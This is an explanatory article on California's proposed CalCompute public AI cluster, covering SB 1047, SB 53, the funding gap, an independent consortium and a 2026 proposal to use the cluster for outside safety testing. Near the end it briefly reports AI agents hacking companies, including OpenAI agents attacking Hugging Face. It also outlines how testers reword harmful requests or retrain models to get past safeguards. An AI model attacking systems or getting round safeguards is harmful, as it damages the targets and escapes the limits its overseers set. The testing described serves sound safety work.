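# CalCompute: California's Plan for a Public AI Computing Cluster

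## The shortage of computing power for researchers, and the first proposal in SB 1047 (2024)

CalCompute is a proposed publicly owned computing cluster for artificial intelligence (AI) research in California. State Senator Scott Wiener first proposed it in February 2024 as part of SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in September 2024. Wiener then included the proposal in a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later. As of December 2026, the cluster does not exist. SB 53 provides only for a group to design it, and that step still needs funding from the Legislature.

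### Compute, and who has it

"Compute" is the industry's word for the processing power used to train, run or test AI models. Most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many simple calculations at once. Training a large model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers inside it as it processes an enormous body of text or images. One chip would take far too long, so developers spread the job over thousands of chips, which have to exchange intermediate results constantly. A computing cluster is a set of chips connected by a network fast enough for that exchange. GPUs scattered across university departments can run many small experiments, but they are of little use for training one large model.

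As Wiener introduced it, SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), defined a computing cluster by a network speed of more than 100 gigabits and a theoretical capacity of 10^20 arithmetic operations per second. Its safety rules applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 operations. At full theoretical speed, a cluster with exactly the defined capacity would need about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations, while four of Nvidia's A100 chips, long a standard GPU in AI research, would need more than 2,500 years.

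Public compute is computing capacity that a government funds or owns and gives to researchers and other users on public-interest terms. SB 1047 used the term "public cloud computing cluster" for CalCompute to mean one that the public would own. In the technology business, a "public cloud" is a commercial service, such as Amazon's, that rents computers to anyone who pays.

Universities, nonprofits and startups have far less compute than the leading AI companies, mainly because of its cost, and keeping up gets more expensive every year. Allen and Taufer (2026) write in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, an article for the Computing Community Consortium, a US body of computing researchers, that the compute behind notable AI models doubles roughly every five months. At that rate it grows about fivefold each year, so a machine that a laboratory buys on a three-year grant falls far behind the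 frontier before the grant runs out. Commercial cloud services can meet the needs of leading-edge research but tend to be prohibitively expensive for it, according to *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025). They suit projects that need a lot of capacity for a short time better than those that need it all year.

Allen and Taufer report that companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and that the research group Epoch AI identified none that originated in academia. They also cite a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers, now a historical baseline, in which a typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Resources also differ between universities. The annual research spending needed to rank in the top tenth of US doctoral computing departments rose from $28.5 million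 to $45.5 million in the latest year of data, while spending near the bottom of the range hardly changed.

Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, examined how much computing power researchers used. They selected 5,889 papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that underlie chatbots and similar systems, from the 34,828 papers that eight leading AI conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. They used a language model to extract the hardware details from each paper and surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers. The median accepted paper used four GPUs. The mean was about 46 because a small number of projects used far more.

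Academic groups led 4,851 of the papers in the study and industry led 1,425. A typical academic paper did not use markedly fewer GPUs than a typical industry one, but companies dominated the high end when Hao and colleagues measured total computing speed instead of counting chips. Papers on pre-training, the stage in which developers build a model from scratch, used significantly more GPUs than papers that adapted or ran existing models, but only about 13% of the papers dealt with pre-training. On this evidence, a shortage of compute does not stop academics from publishing, but it is associated with a heavy concentration on work that needs only a few chips.

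These figures are imprecise. Only about one paper in six stated how many GPUs its authors had used. In the 312 papers the team checked by hand, the language model recovered a GPU count from 116, while the authors could supply one for 288. Where both numbers existed, 46% of authors reported more GPUs than their paper did, in some cases probably because they ran experiments that were left out of the final version. A study of papers also cannot count the projects that researchers never started because they lacked hardware, which is the loss that advocates of public compute care about most.

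It is even less clear whether more compute makes for better research. Hao and colleagues found that institutions with more computing power produced more-cited papers, but they caution that reputation, money and professional networks probably account for part of the link between resources and success. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), a later study of papers from leading conferences on language processing, reports a contrary result. The argument for a public cluster is therefore stronger when it rests on the range of questions that outsiders can study than when it rests on producing more influential papers. The gap in access is real, but that does not prove that any given remedy would close it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review of research on advanced AI, named unequal access to compute as a main driver of the divide in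 AI research, which is most visible between large companies and academic laboratories, but also noted a lack of evidence on feasible solutions.

None of this work measured access to computing power among startups, nonprofits or community groups, which were prominent among the intended users when Wiener proposed CalCompute. The argument that they face a shortage is based on the cost of computing power.

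### The cluster in Wiener's first bill

SB 1047 was chiefly a safety bill. Its final version would have applied to developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute to train. These developers would have had to write and follow safety protocols, keep the ability to shut the models down, hire outside auditors every year and report safety incidents. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers and let the Attorney General sue. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), three advocacy groups co-sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action.

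The last of these, Economic Security California Action, put the most public emphasis on the cluster. Its press release for the bill's introduction, *Landmark CA legislation would create 'public cloud' allowing equitable AI access* (2024), presented CalCompute first and the safety rules second. In it, Wiener said the cluster would let startups, researchers and community groups take part in developing large AI systems, and would help align those systems with the needs of California communities. Teri Olle, the group's director, argued that a handful of corporations dominated the AI market and that people with promising ideas in science or medicine could not get the tools to pursue them.

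SB 1047 would have added section 11547.7 to the Government Code, directing California's Department of Technology to commission consultants "to create" a public cloud computing cluster called CalCompute. The cluster's "primary focus" would have been research into the safe and secure deployment of large-scale AI models and "fostering equitable innovation". It would have included a "fully owned and hosted" cloud platform, staff to run it, and staff to train and support its users. The consultants would have had to include people from national laboratories, public universities, and relevant professional associations or private companies.

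Seven subjects had to go into the consultants' plan:

- the existing market in cloud computing, including the dominant providers, their prices, and the scope that CalCompute should have
- ways to form partnerships to build and maintain the system
- rules for choosing projects and deciding what each would receive
- a process for judging appropriate uses and limiting harm further down the line
- the computing resources and expertise that California could call on in a security, health or natural-disaster emergency
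- the state's investment in training technology workers
- the likely effect of CalCompute on keeping such workers in public employment

The department would report to the Legislature every year on the consultants' progress, and it could accept private donations, grants and local funds in addition to state money. The section did not specify a size, budget, site or completion date. It also did not define who could use the cluster. The closest the bill came was a general finding at its start that access to compute should extend to academic researchers and startups as well as large companies. Under its closing subdivision, the whole section would become operative only once the Legislature appropriated money for it in a budget act.

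### The August rewrite

This text barely changed for five months. The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took it up on June 18. The committee's staff analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), lists Wiener's commitments for later amendments, including one to place CalCompute in the state's university system rather than in the Department of Technology. The July 3 version of the bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), still gave the job to the department and its consultants. The only visible substantive change to the section was that the consultants could come from any university, including private ones.

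The next amendment came on August 19, 2024, according to the California Legislature's list of versions. It replaced the consultants with a consortium within the Government Operations Agency (GovOps), which includes the Department of Technology. The final text, which the Legislature passed on August 28 and 29, gave this consortium a smaller job.

| | Bill as introduced, February 7, 2024 | Final bill, August 2024 |
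|---|---|---|
| Responsible body | Department of Technology | GovOps |
| Who does the work | Commissioned consultants | A consortium of 14 members |
| Task | Create the cluster | Develop a framework for creating it |
| Purpose | Research into safe and secure deployment of large models; equitable innovation | "Safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable" AI, through research that benefits the public and wider access to compute |
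| Home of the cluster | None named | University of California, "to the extent possible" |
| Report to the Legislature | Every year | One, by January 1, 2026 |
| Private donations | To the department | To the University of California, if it hosts the cluster |
| Condition | Budget appropriation | Budget appropriation |

Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that CalCompute was moving to the University of California to support open-source and academic research that may lack access to large-scale compute. The bill, however, asked the consortium only for "reasonable efforts" to place the cluster there. Calvin does not explain the bigger change, which turned an order to create a cluster into an order to describe one. The same amendments removed a proposed AI regulator, the Frontier Model Division, after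 complaints about institutional overhead, and gave its main duties to GovOps. A wish for a leaner bill may have shaped the CalCompute section as well, but Calvin does not make that connection.

The rewrite improved the plan in some ways. Apart from a survey of the market, the original plan did not require an estimate of what the cluster would cost the state to build and run. The final bill required that estimate, recommendations on funding sources, governance and how to choose users and projects, and a detailed account of any proposed deals with technology companies. It also added labor organizations, ethicists and consumer advocates to the universities and national laboratories from which members would be drawn. The Secretary of Government Operations would select eight of the 14 members, and the leaders of the Senate and the Assembly would select three each.

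Research into the safe deployment of large models had originally been half of the cluster's "primary focus", but the final bill listed safety as one of four qualities of the AI that CalCompute should advance. The final bill also dropped the inquiry into emergency computing, although the launch publicity had included disaster response. If the bill had become law, it would have guaranteed only a report, and only after an appropriation.

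### The veto, and the case for trying again

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to the bill's safety rules and did not mention CalCompute or public computing. He wrote that the rules covered models based on their cost and the amount of computation used to develop them, although smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the rules did not depend on whether a system was used in high-risk settings or with sensitive data. He feared they could create a false sense of security and slow innovation.

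That silence is weak evidence of support, but it does mean that the governor recorded no objection to a public cluster and that the proposal failed because of the rest of the bill. A California governor can strike individual items from an appropriation, but must accept or reject an ordinary bill whole.

In January 2025, Natalie Foster, president of the Economic Security Project, urged legislators not to abandon CalCompute along with SB 1047. She made the case in *If California actually wants to lead on AI*, a guest commentary for the California news site CalMatters. Foster had a stake in the proposal because her organization is affiliated with Economic Security California Action, the co-sponsor that had championed it.

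Foster called compute the highway system of the AI revolution and wrote that three companies, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, dominate it. Because nobody can build an advanced model without compute, she argued, their control of it is a barrier to smaller firms. She proposed a public option, a service that the government provides alongside private ones, as it does with the Postal Service. It would serve government agencies, researchers, and entrepreneurs who can't afford current prices. Because it would not have to earn a profit, it could put public needs ahead of commercial ones. She thought California was the right place to start because it is home to Silicon Valley and has the world's fifth-largest economy, and she expected a state cluster to serve as a template for federal action. She also urged quick action because the largest companies were already spending billions to extend their lead.

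Foster makes two claims that need separate support. Studies of academic computing support her first claim, that many capable people lack access, at least for researchers. Her second claim, that a state cluster would loosen the hold of three of the world's largest companies, is much bigger and depends on the cluster's size. A modest cluster could transform the work of a few hundred laboratories without changing the cloud market. Foster did not propose a size for CalCompute or estimate its cost. Her comparison to highways is also weak, because GPUs age within a few years and somebody has to decide who gets to use them, whereas a road lasts for decades and is open to nearly everyone.

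## What SB 53 enacted in 2025: the consortium, the University of California and the report

Wiener revived CalCompute early in 2025 in a much smaller bill. The March 5 text, preserved in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025), had two parts. One would have set up a consortium to design the cluster, much like the one in the final text of SB 1047, but with its report due a year later, by January 1, 2027. The other would have protected employees who reported dangerous practices at companies that had used at least $100 million of computing power to train a model. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* described the early SB 53 as largely a whistleblower bill and reported some disappointment among AI safety advocates that Wiener had left out SB 1047's reporting and auditing rules.

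In this form the bill met almost no resistance. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) had received no letters of opposition when it heard the bill on April 8, and the Senate voted 37 to 0 for it on May 28 (California Legislature, 2025).

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a group of experts to propose a policy for the most advanced models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley led the group, which published its California Report on Frontier AI Policy in June 2025. On July 9, Wiener announced amendments that drew on the report and added the bill's rules for AI developers. The amendments required the largest developers to publish their safety protocols, report on each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Encode AI (2025), one of the bill's sponsors, welcomed the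 amendments the same day.

Wiener then narrowed these rules to meet objections from industry. In its September 11 analysis of *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed 13 such changes, none of which concerned CalCompute. Among other things, Wiener dropped a requirement for outside audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

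### Whether the governor's experts shaped the CalCompute section

When Newsom signed the bill, the Economic Security Project's press release *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing California as Global Leader in AI* (2025) presented the whole law, including CalCompute, as following the experts' recommendations. Little supports this for CalCompute, since the consortium was in the bill more than three months before the report came out.

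The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 16 staff analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), described the report as focused on transparency, incident reporting and which developers to regulate. It justified CalCompute separately, citing the shortage of computing power at universities. The sponsors' letter in the same analysis matched four recommendations from the report to four parts of the bill, none of which was CalCompute. The letter discussed the cluster afterwards, comparing it to one under way in New York, although its closing lines combined the two subjects. Neither the committee nor the sponsors cited any passage of the report in support of a public cluster.

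At least one of the report's leaders shared the concern behind CalCompute. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis quoted Li telling the Washington Post in 2024 that the public sector was lagging well behind industry in resources and talent. The Post article also reported that Stanford's language-processing group had 68 GPUs, while Meta was aiming to acquire 350,000. But Li's comments in a newspaper interview don't show that the report recommended public compute.

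### The cluster that the law describes

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) added the CalCompute provisions to the Government Code as section 11546.8. Subdivision (a) establishes the consortium within GovOps, with the sole task of developing "a framework for the creation of a public cloud computing cluster".

Under subdivision (b), the cluster's purpose is to advance AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". The framework must pursue this by, at minimum, fostering research and innovation that benefits the public and "expanding access to computational resources". The law does not define these terms or specify who should get access. The 16 findings that open SB 53 do not mention access to compute, though those of SB 1047 did. Wiener and the sponsors consistently described CalCompute as a cluster for researchers and startups, but a consortium could recommend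 one for university researchers alone and still comply with the law.

Supporters' claims about safety research also go further than the law's text. In April, Wiener told the Senate Judiciary Committee that CalCompute would conduct research into the safe and secure deployment of large models. That wording comes from the first draft of SB 1047 and is not in SB 53. Assembly staff wrote that the cluster would support "AI research and safety testing", but section 11546.8 does not mention testing. Safety research would fit the law's stated aims, but the law reserves no computing time for it.

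Subdivision (d) more concretely requires CalCompute to include "a fully owned and hosted cloud platform", people to operate and maintain it, and people to train and support its users. The first requirement appears to rule out the cheapest way to start, buying time on commercial clouds and giving it to researchers. It doesn't specify the owner, which could be the state, the University of California (UC) or a new public body. It is also unclear whether "hosted" would allow publicly owned chips in a rented data center. The staffing requirements matter because a biologist or a small nonprofit, for example, may need an engineer's help to get a program running across many chips.

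Like the first draft of SB 1047, the section sets no size, budget or completion date.

### The report and the people who would write it

The consortium's only product would be a report containing the framework, which GovOps would send to the Legislature by January 1, 2027. Subdivision (f) requires seven elements:

- a survey of the public, private and nonprofit cloud computing infrastructure that California already has
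- the cost to the state of building and maintaining CalCompute, with possible sources of funding
- recommendations on how to govern and run it
- recommendations on the terms of use, including a process for choosing users and projects
- an analysis of the state's technology workforce and of fair ways to strengthen it, including CalCompute's part in this
- a detailed description of any proposed partnership, contract or licensing agreement with companies or other nongovernmental bodies
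- recommendations on how CalCompute can give priority to the existing public sector workforce

Most of the hard decisions fall under the second and fourth elements. A cluster that gives a few teams thousands of chips each needs a different design and selection process from one that gives thousands of students a few chips each. The law does not indicate which should take priority.

The sixth element allows technology companies a limited role. Any proposed deal must be consistent with the ownership and staffing requirements and with the effort to place the cluster at UC. A chipmaker could therefore sell or donate equipment, but it would be hard to defend a plan in which a cloud company owned the machines and leased them to the state.

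The consortium would have 14 members.

| Seats | Members | Appointed by |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Representatives of UC, other public and private academic research institutions, and national laboratories | Secretary of Government Operations |
| 4 | Experts in technology and AI, to give technical assistance | Secretary of Government Operations |
| 3 | Representatives of labor organizations whose workers are affected | Speaker of the Assembly |
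| 3 | Representatives of stakeholder groups, such as ethicists and consumer advocates | Senate Rules Committee |

The March text set the same number of members and the same split of eight, three and three among the appointing authorities, but it did not fix a number of seats for any group. It also allowed staff from other state agencies to serve. By July, Wiener had removed that provision and guaranteed labor three seats. Those seats and the two elements of the report that deal with the workforce give unions a larger formal role in CalCompute than startups, which have no seats of their own.

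The secretary, who is appointed by the governor, would choose eight members, a majority. Because the section has no voting rules, those eight could in principle settle the framework over the objections of the six chosen by legislative leaders. The section also has no conflict-of-interest rule of its own, so it would not stop a cloud provider's employee from taking one of the four expert seats, although the state's general ethics laws might apply.

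Members would receive reimbursement for expenses but no pay. The consortium would dissolve once GovOps submitted the report, so it could not revise the cost estimates or oversee construction. The law does not direct any agency to carry out the design. To build CalCompute, lawmakers would have to make a new decision and a new appropriation.

### The University of California's part

Subdivision (c) requires the consortium to make "reasonable efforts" to have CalCompute established within UC "to the extent possible". UC has no obligation to host, fund or run the cluster. If UC declined, the consortium could show that it had tried and recommend another host.

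The wording may be this soft because California's constitution gives UC's governing board, the Regents, broad independence from the Legislature. But none of the committee analyses offers this explanation, and the indirect evidence is mixed. The University of California's *Annual SGR Year-End Briefing 2025* (2025), a summary of the year's legislation by the university's government relations office, describes several bills that "request" UC to do what they require of the California State University, a separate public system. One of these is AB 466, on information about organ donation for new students. The briefing also describes bills that require UC to act, such as AB 602, on protecting students who seek medical treatment after using drugs. SB 53's wording would make just as much sense if the Legislature had not yet reached any agreement with UC about hosting a cluster.

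UC supported SB 53 but did not sponsor it. Its briefing lists the bill among 28 such measures with a significant impact on the university and describes the consortium as one that "includes UC". UC asked the governor to sign 12 of the bills it supported that year, but the entry for SB 53 does not record such a request. The briefing also does not commit UC to running the consortium's cluster.

If UC became the host, subdivision (j) would let it accept private donations to implement CalCompute. The section does not cap these gifts or restrict who may give them, so a technology company could pay for much of a cluster whose supporters hoped to reduce dependence on technology companies. The requirement to describe proposed partnerships in detail would reveal some of these arrangements, but only those the consortium knew about before it dissolved.

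### Why SB 53 did not create CalCompute

Subdivision (k) makes the whole section operative "only upon an appropriation in a budget act, or other measure", and SB 53 itself appropriated nothing. Until the Legislature provides money for this purpose, the section is in the Government Code but has no effect. The secretary has no duty to appoint anyone, GovOps does not owe the Legislature a report, and the consortium does not exist, despite the opening words "There is hereby established". The condition applies only to section 11546.8, so the rules for AI developers and the whistleblower protections did not have to wait for funding.

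The deadline is January 1, 2027, regardless of when lawmakers appropriate the money. If they did so after that date, the section would take effect with its deadline already past, and they would probably have to amend it.

SB 53 therefore does not itself create CalCompute. The Legislature must first fund the consortium and, after receiving its report, decide whether to build anything. The Economic Security Project omitted these steps when it said on the day of the signing that SB 53 "creates" CalCompute. Economic Security California Action's *California Assembly Passes SB 53, A World-Leading Advancement of AI Safety* (2025) had used similar language two weeks earlier, and Senator Scott Wiener's office described the bill as establishing a public cluster. Encode AI (2025) and its allies in the same campaign were more accurate in an August letter to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, writing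 that the bill would set up a consortium to develop recommendations. The Assembly's floor analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), was the most exact, describing the bill as providing, "upon appropriation", for the creation of a framework to create a cluster.

### What the planning would cost

The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on August 20, gives the main official estimate of the consortium's cost. GovOps told the committee that the consortium's work would cost $2.5 million in total, for expert contractors, infrastructure planning, and staff to manage the project, do research and write the report. GovOps could not break the figure down. The committee's own estimate ranged from the high hundreds of thousands of dollars to the low millions. The committee expected members' expenses to add the low tens of thousands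 at most.

GovOps expected contract workers to do most of the work on the report because the deadline was so close. The report had to recommend ways to give priority to public employees.

The $2.5 million would pay only for planning. The committee did not estimate the cost of buying and installing the cluster. It said UC's cost of operating the cluster was unknown but potentially significant, and that private donations might offset part of it. UC was in a poor position to absorb a new expense because, by UC's account, the 2025 state budget had deferred $129.7 million of its base funding, or 3%, to the following year.

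According to the same analysis, the state's Department of Justice expected to spend about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million in each later year on its duties under the July version of the bill, and said it could not do the work without extra money. Planning CalCompute would have been a one-time expense roughly equal to one year of that work. Yet the Legislature made only the CalCompute section wait for an appropriation. Cost alone does not explain this difference, and the committee did not discuss it. SB 1047 had contained the same kind of condition, so Wiener may have carried it over.

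### Sponsors and opponents

Encode (also listed in the records as Encode Justice and Encode AI), Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53. The first two had also sponsored SB 1047. By September, SB 53's supporters included UC, the AI company Anthropic, Common Sense Media, the California Federation of Labor Unions and the state branch of the Service Employees International Union.

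The opponents were mainly business and technology associations. In September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, the Consumer Technology Association and two other groups as opposed. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two others opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it further.

The opponents' published arguments concern the rules for developers. The Chamber of Progress objected that the definition of catastrophic risk was vague and that the safety protocols would burden startups, and it tied its opposition to the bill's "recent amendments". The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies argued that the law should cover models according to their risk instead of their developers' size. They also objected to the reporting deadlines, the penalties, and the disclosure of sensitive security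 information. Neither group's letters, as the committee reproduced them in July and in abridged form in September, contain an objection to CalCompute. The timing also suggests that CalCompute did not prompt the opposition, since the Senate Judiciary Committee had received none while the bill consisted of CalCompute and whistleblower protections.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2024), a civil liberties group, had already distinguished CalCompute from the rules for developers in March 2024, when it offered to support SB 1047 if Wiener amended it. It presented CalCompute as a way to promote competition and fairness, but called the rules abstract and confusing.

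Support for SB 53 needs the same care. Anthropic's letter listed the bill's main provisions and praised its transparency requirements without mentioning the cluster, so the company's support for the bill is little evidence of its view on public compute. The absence of objections is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Section 11546.8 committed no money and a group that disliked a state-owned competitor to commercial clouds could save its arguments for the budget.

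## 2026: no state money, an independent consortium and a new role in safety testing

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, but its CalCompute section stayed inactive because nobody had funded it. The first real chance to fund it was the 2026–27 state budget. The governor proposes a budget in January and revises it in May, and the Legislature passes it in June.

### What the budget paid for

Newsom's administration did request money for a different part of SB 53. The Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 4 Agenda* (2026) for April 23 lists a request from the Department of Technology for one permanent manager and $360,000 in one-time money for temporary staff and consultants. They would review the law's definitions of AI models and developers every year, assess risks, consult outside experts and report to the Legislature. This work did not concern CalCompute, so the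 money could not bring section 11546.8 into force. The Assembly Budget Committee's *Agenda* (2026) for April 28 lists the same request, and its items for GovOps do not include CalCompute.

The May revision did not change this. On May 21, the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review had three new GovOps items on its agenda, two on federal grants for job training and one on sharing education data. The five GovOps items it listed for its closing votes on May 28 did not include CalCompute either.

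GovOps did win staff support for other new spending. The committee's staff recommended $4 million a year for the California Education Learning Lab, which gives grants to college teachers, although the Legislature's fiscal analysts had advised rejecting the funding because the state expected deficits. Staff also recommended about $3.6 million for a new civil rights office. Either sum would have covered the $2.5 million that GovOps had estimated for planning CalCompute. Under the same agenda, $25 million from a canceled semiconductor research center in Sunnyvale would return to the state's General Fund. Money was tight, but the consortium would have cost so little that leaving it out looks like a choice of priorities.

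StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026) reports that CalCompute was "omitted" from the budget during a May review. The April agendas suggest that the administration had never made a budget request for it, so "omitted" probably does not mean that the governor withdrew one.

The final figures are less clear. The State of California's *Schedule 9* (2026), a table of spending by department, shows GovOps' budget rising from $24.2 million to $40.0 million, an increase larger than the new requests on the May 28 agenda. The table does not divide the total by project. On September 1, the California Legislature passed AB 113, the *Budget Act of 2026* (2026), which amended the GovOps item along with many others.

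Later events are better evidence that no money came. In November, GovOps was still recommending a way to fund CalCompute, and on December 1 StateScoop reported that an outside group had taken over the planning because of the lack of money. Both would be odd if the Legislature had already funded the consortium.

Section 11546.8 therefore still has no effect, and GovOps does not owe the Legislature a report. In August 2026, however, the state's online list of reports due to the Legislature still gave January 1, 2027 as GovOps' due date for the CalCompute report. The list's entry, *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, repeats the deadline in the law but leaves out the condition attached to it.

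### A consortium that appointed itself

An outside group is now writing its own CalCompute report. In May 2026, the group was called the UC CalCompute Coalition, and it correctly explained on its website that the state could not form the consortium until the Legislature provided money. It was lobbying for that money and collecting nominations for all 14 consortium seats.

After the budget left CalCompute out, the group decided to form the consortium itself. Its director, Daniel Romo, told StateScoop that the group had been working with GovOps and decided it had the connections to do so. "GovOps gave us their blessing and we moved forward," he said. The group now calls itself the 2026 CalCompute Consortium. According to StateScoop, it includes researchers from seven California universities, among them Stanford and the University of Southern California, and other organizations such as Empire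 AI, New York's public computing program.

The new name makes the group easy to confuse with the body in the law, although the two have little in common beyond the subject of their reports. StateScoop's article first describes the work as led by CalCompute, "the state's initiative", and then explains that an independent organization had assembled the consortium.

| | Consortium described in SB 53 | Independent consortium |
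|---|---|---|
| Status | Part of GovOps, once funded | Nonprofit with no powers under SB 53 |
| Who chooses the members | Secretary of Government Operations, Speaker of the Assembly, Senate Rules Committee | The group itself |
| Guaranteed seats | Research institutions, technical experts, labor, and other stakeholders | None in law |
| Money for planning | $2.5 million, by GovOps' estimate | About $13,700 sought in a public appeal |
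| Contents of the report | Seven elements required by law | The same subjects, by choice |
| After the report | Dissolves | Hopes to maintain a map of computing resources |

Romo's statement is the only evidence of GovOps' approval, and he did not say what form the approval took. Even a formal endorsement would not allow GovOps to waive the Legislature's funding condition or give it authority over the six seats that belong to legislative leaders. GovOps could share information with Romo's group, accept the finished report and pass it on, but the report would be a voluntary submission that lawmakers could use or ignore.

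The lack of appointed members matters most for labor, which would have three seats on the official consortium. StateScoop mentions no union in its description of the independent group's membership. The group can interview workers and consult unions, but labor would still lack the formal say that those seats would provide.

The group's finances are mostly unclear. In July 2026, the nonprofit CalCompute, as the group then called itself, was asking for donations on Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects. It wanted $3,700 for AI language models to help with research, summaries and editing, and $10,000 to rent computing power for testing AI models, repeating published experiments and getting a realistic idea of costs. The $13,700 total is about 0.5% of GovOps' estimate for the official consortium. The two budgets are not directly comparable, because most of GovOps' money would have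 paid for contractors and staff, while the appeal asked for nothing toward salaries.

The appeal said the group was not a government agency but had "the expertise and the mandate" for the work, although SB 53 gives the group no mandate.

### What the independent report may contain

The work plan in the appeal covers all seven subjects that the law requires. The group intended to finish its survey of existing computing resources and its cost analysis in September, its recommendations on governance and use in October, and its work on jobs and partnerships in December. It planned to deliver the report by January 1, 2027.

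Some of its questions are more specific than the law's. One is how heavily the state would have to use a cluster before owning it became cheaper than renting. Another is how to stop people from misusing the cluster, for example by altering an open-weight model (one whose developer has released its trained parameters) to help with an attack. The group also planned to ask what relationship CalCompute should have with UC.

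By December, Romo was emphasizing the survey. He told StateScoop that the report would show which agencies, institutions, cities and communities have computing capacity, which need more, and how they could share it. The group is also identifying public benefit programs that use this capacity and workforce programs that might gain from better access to AI. Romo hopes to turn the survey into a map that organizations can keep using after January.

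A small outside group can do much of this well. It can ask universities what machines they have, and a list of idle or overloaded systems would be useful even if the state never built a cluster. A reliable cost estimate for CalCompute is harder to produce because it depends on the cluster's size and location, suppliers' offers, and what UC would contribute. Neither suppliers nor UC has much reason to make commitments to a group that cannot sign a contract for the state. StateScoop's account of the January report does not mention a cost estimate. If the report lacks one, the Legislature still won't have the figure it most needs to decide whether to build the cluster.

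### GovOps' proposal to use CalCompute for safety testing

While Romo's group worked on its survey, GovOps gave CalCompute a new purpose. On September 18, Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which cited attempts to use AI to make biological weapons and cases of AI agents hacking other companies. The order gave GovOps until November 16 to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws.

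Newsom asked about four subjects in particular: placing independent inspectors inside AI laboratories, having outsiders verify companies' safety documents, creating a "kill switch" for advanced models, and widening the definition of incidents that companies must report. GovOps's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, also included public compute, which Newsom had not asked about.

According to StateScoop, the report calls for the state to establish CalCompute as a publicly owned and operated resource. Independent researchers could use it to test advanced AI systems, evaluate safety measures and look for security weaknesses. GovOps' version is more definite than SB 53 about testing and ownership. It also restores some of the emphasis on safety research that Wiener removed from the proposal in August 2024.

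This is the clearest support for CalCompute from the governor's administration so far, but it was a small part of a large package. The governor's November 18 press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), highlighted mandatory safety standards, outside testing, emergency shutdowns and limits on AI systems that design their own successors. CalCompute was not among its headline proposals.

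### A surcharge on safety assessments

GovOps also recommends funding CalCompute through a surcharge on the fees AI developers would pay to have their models assessed for safety risks. SB 813, which Newsom signed in September 2026, created a system for certifying the outside bodies that do these assessments, called independent verification organizations.

At that illustrative rate, the state would need $50 million in assessment fees to raise the $2.5 million that GovOps once wanted for planning alone. The real income would depend on the rate, the price of an assessment, how many developers buy one and whether they have to. The governor's release describes mandatory outside oversight as a recommendation for future law. As long as assessments are optional, a surcharge would give companies a reason to buy fewer of them.

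A surcharge is also unlikely to raise much before 2028. Newsom's order gives GovOps until May 1, 2027 to publish its criteria for verification organizations, and SB 813 gives it until January 1, 2028 to certify them (The Next Web, 2026). If the Legislature wanted to start planning sooner, it would have to find other money.

The Legislature would have to approve the surcharge, possibly by a two-thirds vote in each house. California's constitution requires that majority for a tax, and it treats most compulsory charges as taxes unless they pay for something specific, such as a service to the payer or the cost of regulating the payer. Lawmakers might be able to argue that a charge on AI developers isn't a tax if it paid for tests of AI models, but this would be harder if it mainly paid for computing time for biologists or local charities.

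The surcharge has an advantage over the donations that SB 53 allows because a company can't stop paying it when it dislikes the results. Researchers could therefore criticize the company's models without risking their computing time.

### Why outside testers need compute, and what else they need

Testing an AI model takes computing power because the tester has to run the model, often many thousands of times. A dangerous behavior may appear in only a few runs out of a thousand, and a safeguard that blocks one wording of a harmful request may fail on another. Some tests also involve retraining the model to find out how easily someone could remove its safeguards. Testing agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, takes more work because each test can produce pages of actions that somebody has to check.

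A 2026 investigation showed how expensive the checking can be. After AI agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Ryan Greenblatt wrote a report on the incident for the evaluation group METR. The Next Web reports that the investigators used an OpenAI model to read the records of about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages between them. The work took six days instead of the planned two and used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI.

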